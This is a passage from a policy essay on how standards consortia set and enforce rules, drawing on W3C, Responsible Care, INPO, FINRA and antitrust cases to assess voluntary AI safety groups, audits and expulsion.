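After strict firms leave, a single vote can lower the standard further. In the earlier example of nine firms, majority voting lowered the standard from 7 to 5 when four lenient firms joined. If strict firms leave once the standard is at least three points below what they prefer, the founders that prefer 9 and 8 will go. Four of the seven remaining members want a standard below 5, so it drops to 4 without anyone else joining, and the founder that prefers 7 leaves too.

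A two-thirds threshold slows this down. The standard stays at 6 when the four newcomers join, and only the founder that prefers 9 leaves. But its departure makes it harder for the others to block cuts, so the standard falls when a fifth lenient newcomer joins, rather than a seventh as it would have with all five founders present.

Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues (2006) study chains of departures like these in *On exiting after voting*. They find that when members decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do, some may leave in a panic, each going only because it expects others to go, although all would be better off staying. If members instead decide one after another, in public, only those with a real reason to leave do so.

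The argument assumes that every member wants the others to stay, which may not be true of a safety group with a careless member. The same researchers earlier studied clubs whose founders vote on candidates and can leave if they dislike the result. Under certain assumptions, requiring a unanimous vote to admit a candidate was the only rule that kept every founder in the club and gave none a reason to vote dishonestly. Unanimity would protect a strict founder from the chain above, but it would also let one founder keep out a competitor.

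### Firms that find a rule too costly

The companies that opposed the promise EFF proposed never had to leave W3C. Major browsers already supported the copy-protection standard before the vote, so withholding W3C's endorsement would not have removed it from the web. If W3C had insisted on the promise, the companies could probably have kept using the standard without its approval. A good alternative can protect a firm from a rule it opposes without the firm resigning or even openly threatening to.

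Patent rules offer broader evidence of how much bodies demand from such firms. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) collected the rules of nearly 60 bodies, mostly in computing, electronics and telecommunications. They gave each body up to four points for friendliness to the companies that propose standards, with one point each for being a special-interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by majority vote and having started after 1995. They also scored whether the body required those companies to promise to license patents freely or on reasonable terms, and to accept binding procedures for disputes.

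Friendlier bodies demanded less, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. None of the bodies with only corporate members required free patent licences, while 24% of the others did. Being a special-interest group and having only corporate members were most consistently linked to weaker demands. The link with majority voting was less certain. This suggests that when a growing consortium admits universities, charities or public agencies, it may also have stricter rules, although bodies that already planned to be strict may have been more willing to admit them.

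If competition alone weakened rules, bodies with more rivals should have demanded less. The average body had about 14 rivals in its technical field, and Chiao and colleagues found no sign that the number made a difference. However, they compared bodies with similar friendliness scores, which would hide much of the effect if competition works by encouraging companies to set up friendlier bodies. Their data also cover only the rules in October 2002, so they can't show whether any body loosened its rules after a rival appeared.

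### The browser makers' rival

W3C itself faced a rival over HTML, the language of web pages. In June 2004 about 60 people attended a W3C workshop on web applications. Mozilla and Opera, two browser makers, wanted to improve HTML gradually so that existing pages would keep working. Many others wanted to replace it with newer formats. The browser makers' side lost two non-binding polls on extending HTML, by 11 votes to 8 and by 14 to 8 (W3C, 2004). W3C then decided to put no resources into the idea.

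Ian Hickson of Opera wrote that every browser maker present had supported some version of the proposal but that they were "easily out-numbered by the non-browser members" (W3C, *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*). This is a clear case of a broad membership outvoting the firms that would have to carry out the decision.

Within days, employees of Apple, Mozilla and Opera launched a rival group, the WHATWG. They had already been working on their proposals by private email for several months, so the vote can't have been their only reason. They hadn't planned a permanent split, since the group promised in its *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004) to submit the results to a standards organisation.

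The browser makers eventually won. Under an agreement set out by W3C (2019), WHATWG leads HTML development, and W3C dropped its plans for the next version of its own standard. W3C may decline to endorse a WHATWG draft, but most of the agreement isn't legally binding. W3C now describes the WHATWG text as the current HTML standard, replacing all earlier ones. HTML that no browser supports is useless, so browser makers could lose a vote and still decide what happened, as they could with website certificates.

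This was not a race to lower standards, since Hickson's main complaint about existing standards was their lack of detail, and WHATWG promised to specify how browsers should handle even faulty pages. WHATWG also became more formal as it gained power. Its *Further working mode changes* describes a patent policy and governance structure that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had developed for the group.

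The change reduced the influence of people who review web standards for accessibility or privacy. They now have to raise objections with WHATWG, and its steering group hears disputes before W3C's director does. The agreement also preserves one difference in strictness. WHATWG accepts a feature if browser makers commit to supporting it, while W3C, when endorsing a standard, treats a feature as optional information until two implementations exist.

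The HTML split is a better guide to who can leave a standards body successfully than to what happens afterwards. W3C considered two competing versions "generally harmful", since website developers need one language that works everywhere, which gave both groups a strong reason to reunite. Two AI safety groups could keep different testing rules indefinitely without breaking anyone's software. But frontier developers resemble the browser makers in that a rule about training frontier models achieves little if the companies that train them leave for another group.

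### Do rival groups race downwards?

Forest certification is a closer comparison for AI safety standards than HTML is, because certified firms bear costs partly for other people's benefit. The Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups helped to found, certifies that timber comes from well-managed forests. The American forest industry's trade association responded with its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* found that both schemes became more prescriptive over time.

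In a simple race to the bottom, competition from a cheaper label would have forced the Council to loosen its rules, and the industry scheme would have had no reason to tighten its own. Lerner and Tirole's model suggests why the industry scheme might tighten anyway. Someone buying a plank can't inspect the forest, so a label that is obviously too soft won't persuade a doubtful buyer.

But the industry scheme mostly added requirements that cost firms little, and the same model can explain that. If buyers and campaigners judge a label by how much its rulebook covers, a scheme can persuade them most cheaply by adding rules that are easy to meet. Two schemes in one country also can't show that rivalry caused the tightening, because campaigners were pressuring both.

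Among the AI groups of 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI come closest to such a contest. Both want to handle reports of safety and security incidents, so incident reporting is the best place to look for a race toward stricter or weaker standards.

Suppose the Authority required its members to report every near miss, while the Alliance left reporting optional. In a race to the bottom, a developer would leave the Authority for the Alliance, or threaten to, and the Authority would then make some of its own reporting optional. The developer's conduct would matter as much as the written rules, because if it kept reporting near misses after it moved, it probably left for some other reason.

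In a race upwards, the Alliance would make reporting compulsory after the Authority did. The evidence would be stronger if no major accident in between could explain the change. The new rule would also have to burden the Alliance's members. Requiring them to report failures they could otherwise have kept quiet would tighten the standard, whereas requiring them to appoint a contact person for incidents would only lengthen the rulebook, much as the easy forestry rules did. Both groups could make this easier to judge by publishing, without naming the companies, how many reports they receive and how many concern incidents that outsiders didn't already know about.

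Customers and governments will influence which way such a race goes. If a government accepted membership of either group as equal proof of responsible conduct, the stricter group's name would lose much of its extra value. In the numerical example, once the two names are worth the same to the firm, the consortium has to cut its standard from 7 to 4 to keep the firm as a member. A government that recognises several groups can limit this by setting a minimum standard for all of them, which raises the lowest standard a departing firm can move to.

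## Audits, expulsion and pressure from outside

Strict rules do little good if members can ignore them and stay in the group. The best-documented example is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry started in October 1989. Federal law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year whether or not they belong to the programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

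The programme was a response to a loss of public trust after the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's trade association required all of its roughly 180 member firms, which together made most of the industry's output, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices.

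The codes specified what firms had to set up but not what they had to achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could meet it by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant who added up the figures saw individual firms' results. The association could expel a firm that persistently broke the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

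### Who joined, and whether they improved

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in the same line of business. Members of the programme tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than comparable non-members.

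The number of members in the sample grew by nearly a quarter, from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The newcomers were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but King and Lenox found little evidence that they differed from existing members. They also found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones. The growth therefore seems to have changed the mix of members little, and the programme's weaknesses existed before the newcomers joined.

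Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year (standard error 0.014) on a scale where one unit is roughly the typical spread between similar plants. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. But that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results are stronger evidence that membership had no large benefit than that it did harm.

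King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The programme may have led critics to concentrate on the firms outside it, which then cleaned up faster.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because firms chose whether to join. Dirty firms might have joined because they found it difficult to cut pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to enter the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing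 such plants with similar ones outside the programme should isolate the effect of membership.

Their early estimates, from 2,735 plants, were mostly too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The main estimate ranged from a 2% fall to a 12% rise in pollution per employee. They later used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset between three and four years of that decline.

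The method assumes that what happens in New Jersey doesn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. The estimate would make the programme look better than it was if Dow used what it learned in one plant to clean up the other, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. The two sets of results differ, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither shows a meaningful reduction.

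For accidents, however, the same two researchers estimated that membership helped. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66, which would still save $180 million a year. Since the first estimate is more than four times the second, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

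The programme may have worked better on accidents because accidents hurt the company that has them. An explosion can close a plant and make the news, while routine emissions do the company little harm. If the same is true of AI, a consortium might be better at preventing embarrassing public failures than at limiting risks that build up out of public view, such as dangerous capabilities in models a company uses only internally.

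Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care. Some of that protection may have come from improvements in safety. But a programme that reassures outsiders also reduces the pressure on members to improve.

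### When outsiders began to check

The association announced in 2002 that members would need certification from independent auditors. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the system started in 2005, every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007, and certificates lasted three years. Criticism from researchers may have helped bring this about. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme.

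The audits had no clear effect on pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible change due to certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 plants.

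One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, not results. A company had to show that it set environmental goals and tracked its progress, but the standard didn't limit its emissions. Nash noticed the same limitation in the association's earlier, optional reviews, which confirmed that a company had a written plan for responding to a transport accident but not that the plan would work.

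Government rules also came to cover most of what Responsible Care required. Their share of the programme's required activities rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% in 2002, according to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, so auditors were mostly checking things that companies already had to do. The draft's preliminary results hint at a larger effect in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have taken a few years to work.

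Audits of management systems are sometimes useful. ISO 14001 certification relies on similar audits, and certified plants complied better with the law. But an AI auditor who checks only that a developer has a risk policy and follows it may repeat the chemical industry's mistake.

Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with factories that by law had to hire private pollution auditors. For some factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI consortium could copy most of this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from members' dues.

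### Groups that removed members

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared programmes in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries, and their results suggested that expulsion affects who joins. Nash also describes how four such programmes differed around 2000.

| Code | Who had to follow it | Outside checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | All members | Optional | Disclosure to other members |
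| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | All members | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | All members | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | Volunteers, about a third of members | None | Peer pressure |

The distributors' association was the toughest. It suspended several firms for missing the first self-assessment deadline in 1992, though all later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three firms that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits, and nine firms lost their memberships for refusing them.

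The distributors wanted these audits partly because a single audit that every supplier accepted saved them trouble. Responsible Care required chemical makers to inspect the distributors that handled their products, so a distributor with ten suppliers might otherwise face ten different inspections. An AI developer that has to satisfy several states, the EU and a number of large customers could come to want a common audit for the same reason.

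By April 2000 auditors had inspected more than 120 distributors and told only three to correct problems and pay for another audit. The low number could mean that distributors were well run, that the worst firms had left or that the audit was easy to pass. Seven chemical makers weren't satisfied and negotiated an additional inspection for distributors of especially hazardous chemicals. It looked at how workers unloaded a truck as well as whether the distributor had a written procedure for it.

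Chemical makers were stricter with their distributors than with each other. Nash reports on interviews at 16 mid-sized members of Responsible Care. Some said the programme had changed little inside their own plants, but all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that transported their chemicals. A firm can stop buying from a careless supplier on its own, without asking a committee of its competitors to approve an expulsion.

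The UN Global Compact has removed far more members than any of these groups. Companies that join commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and must report on their progress every year. According to a press release on CSRwire, the Compact labelled a company "inactive" if it missed two deadlines in a row, and removed it if it stayed inactive for a year. It removed the first 394 companies in January 2008.

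UN Global Compact (2015) announced that it had expelled 657 companies in 2014. The 372 expelled in the second half of the year were about 10% of the companies with a report due. The group still grew, because more companies were joining than leaving. UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* now lists 16,095 delisted participants, including organisations other than businesses.

These numbers are weak evidence of how companies behave, because the Compact removes participants for failing to report, not for breaking its principles. It can keep a company that reports a poor record and remove a small firm that has a good record but misses the deadlines. The policy may still be useful for removing members that have lost interest, which would make it easier for a standards committee to reach a quorum, though some of those members might have been worth keeping. A blog post from Copenhagen Business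 School welcomed the removal of more than 2,300 non-business participants as a sign that the Compact took its rules seriously, but warned that it would make partnerships with such groups harder.

### How much expulsion can enforce

The threat of expulsion works only if the consortium is likely to catch a member that cheats and if the member would mind leaving. Suppose membership is worth *V* a year to a firm and following the rules costs *c* a year. A firm that ignores the rules pays nothing, but each year there is a probability *q* that the consortium catches it and expels it for good. The firm values money next year at *δ* times the same amount today. It will follow the rules only if

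c ≤ V × δq / (1 − δ + δq)

If *V* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, the most that the firm will spend on compliance is as follows.

| Chance of catching a cheat each year | Most the firm will spend on compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 20 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 6 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 3 | 7.5 |
| Certain | 9.0 |

Growth can weaken compliance in this model even if the standard itself doesn't change. If membership doubles and the number of auditors stays the same, the chance of catching a cheat may fall from one in three to one in six. A standard that costs 7 a year to follow would then no longer be worth obeying, for old members as well as new ones. The consortium can avoid this by spending the new members' dues on more auditors.

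Better auditing can't solve the problem if the standard costs more than membership is worth. In this example, a firm would resign rather than spend 20 a year to keep a membership worth 10. To enforce an expensive rule, a consortium therefore needs something outside it, such as a law or an insurer, to make membership more valuable. The American nuclear industry has several such outside incentives.

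### Why nuclear operators accept strict inspections

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) includes every company that runs a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States, yet it is known for demanding standards. Its example suggests that wide membership does not always lead to weak rules.

The nuclear industry founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident brought new regulations and public hostility to companies that had nothing to do with it, and another accident might have ended the industry. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared fate.

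About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other nuclear companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work as well as reading their procedures. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but presents them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their colleagues are doing badly.

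A bad rating also costs an operator money. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident's damage to the public exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, every operator has to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million for each of its reactors. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

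All this is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a reactor. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Commission. The Commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slow peer pressure can be without the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant in private for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board condemning its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid in one spot, which neither INPO nor the Commission had caught in time.

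Rees judged INPO highly successful, but it is hard to measure how much of the improvement in nuclear safety it caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare the members with. The government was also tightening its own rules during those years.

INPO is also an imperfect test of whether growth is harmless, because the whole industry joined in response to the same accident. It didn't start with a few careful operators and then recruit the reluctant ones. It does show that a group can include the worst performers and still make demands of them, provided they can't easily leave.

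### Which of these conditions AI has

A serious accident at one AI developer could bring strict rules for all of them, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals. King and Lenox point out that INPO had few members and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility in Ohio didn't gain customers when one in Pennsylvania had to close a reactor. The leading AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers, staff and investors.

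Competition also makes peer inspections harder. An engineer visiting another utility could take home its methods for training operators without hurting anyone, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn some of Anthropic's most valuable secrets. An AI consortium would probably need inspectors who don't work for a competitor, and few such people have recent experience running a frontier laboratory.

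Ratings for chief executives would be the easiest part to copy. A consortium of six companies could hold such a meeting next month if it had ratings to show, and researchers have already scored companies' published safety policies. But embarrassment alone may not be enough. In June 2000, a decade after Responsible Care started, the chemical association decided to rank its members from 1 to 191 on some aspects of their performance and send them all the list. Later studies of the programme give no sign that the ranking transformed members' behaviour.

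AI has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's insurance. Developers don't have to join a common insurer, and no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. They could voluntarily set up a mutual insurer with premiums based on inspections. Careful companies would have reason to join only if careless ones paid much more, which would give the careless ones reason to stay out. The nuclear industry avoided this problem partly because federal law requires every operator to take part in the accident pool.

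The most important thing AI consortia lack is a regulator. Running a reactor requires a federal licence, so an operator that falls out with INPO and its insurer could lose its whole business. No federal statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, so a developer that left a consortium would lose some of its reputation but could keep selling its models.

### Membership as a condition of doing business

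Federal law gives FINRA, the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the power to fine its members, suspend them or bar them from the industry. Congress first authorised national associations of securities brokers in 1938, and today almost every brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. The Cato Institute, which is sceptical of the usual case for this system, describes FINRA's predecessor and the stock exchanges as having only "a limited degree of self-regulation", with the SEC in ultimate control.

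Because FINRA membership is compulsory, a brokerage can't threaten to leave for a more lenient group. The SEC's control over FINRA's rules also makes it harder for members to vote to weaken them. The three companies behind the Standards Authority are going ahead without either protection. They can copy FINRA's committees and procedures, but expulsion from their Authority would hurt a developer much less than expulsion from FINRA hurts a broker.

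Government supervision would help with antitrust law too. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange for ordering its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers. The exchange had refused to tell the dealers why or let them respond. Its legal duty to regulate its members might have justified a punishment that would otherwise break antitrust law, but not one imposed without a fair procedure.

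A private consortium has no such duty to cite, but it can still expel members in some circumstances. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member wasn't automatically illegal. The expelled firm first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something firms needed to compete.

AI consortia face a trade-off in expelling members. Expulsion is legally safest when membership matters little, but that is also when it is least effective as a threat. If large customers refused to buy from developers outside a consortium, expulsion would become a serious punishment, but an expelled developer would have a much stronger case in court.

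In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that clear rules and a fair hearing reduce antitrust risk. He warned that enforcers would not accept efforts "designed to exclude innovative rivals" as legitimate self-regulation. He also argued that outdated interpretations of antitrust law should not block well-intended programmes. According to a text published by the FTC, enforcers became more receptive to self-regulation as they came to understand its benefits.

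For an AI consortium, this means the evidence behind a rule matters as much as the procedure. A group that expels a start-up for releasing a model without a $20 million test, for example, has a reasonable defence if it can show that the test catches dangers that cheaper ones miss. If the test merely describes how the largest members already work, the start-up can argue that those members were trying to get rid of a competitor.

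### The threat of regulation and the promise of protection

Governments can make companies more willing to join without making membership compulsory, most simply by threatening regulation. Lenox lists this threat among the main reasons for industry programmes. But if a programme averts regulation, firms that never joined escape it too, so small developers may leave it to the large ones to keep the programme going, as in Olson's argument.

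Members that joined to prevent a law also have less reason to comply once the programme succeeds and legislators lose interest. A government could avoid this by passing a law that takes effect on a fixed date unless data show that the industry has met a target. The data would have to come from outside the consortium, as the emissions reports did for Responsible Care. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because the data don't exist.

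A government can also offer rewards only to members. Lenox suggests preference in government contracts, quicker permits and lower fines. Protection from lawsuits would be a more powerful reward. Senate Bill 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate in their defense if they were sued over harm their models caused.

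Responsible Care gave its members a weaker version of this protection. After an accident, a member could argue that it had followed the industry's accepted practices and so hadn't been negligent. King and Lenox suggest that this attracted dirty firms, which had the most to fear from lawsuits. Lenox adds that this defense could start a race to the bottom. If courts judge a company by what is normal in the industry, and every member does a little less, the level of care needed to avoid liability falls.

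In the model of expulsion above, protection from lawsuits makes membership more valuable, so a consortium that catches cheats can enforce a more expensive standard. Without auditors, firms will still spend nothing on compliance, and the protection only gives careless firms another reason to join. A legislature offering this protection should therefore require audits first. It could also deny protection to any company that hid problems from its auditor, even if it still held a certificate when the accident happened.

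### Audits required by law

Some AI developers will soon face independent audits whether or not they join a consortium. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires yearly audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first such state law. The companies that signed the White House commitment have promised to hire auditors sooner, though they could abandon that promise more easily than a legal duty.

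If the law makes every large developer pay for an audit, a consortium's own audit requirement no longer puts its members at a disadvantage to companies outside it. Consortia could then spend less effort persuading companies to accept audits and more on deciding what auditors should measure.

That decision will largely determine whether the audits make AI safer. In a good audit, auditors would confirm that a company follows its own framework and also examine its work directly. They would repeat some of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, try to break its safeguards and check whether staff who reported problems got a response.

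The Illinois law, like the prospect of legislation, could also draw reluctant developers into a consortium. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and a consortium's would be convenient. If they adopted it, the consortium's members would help set the criteria for a legally required audit.
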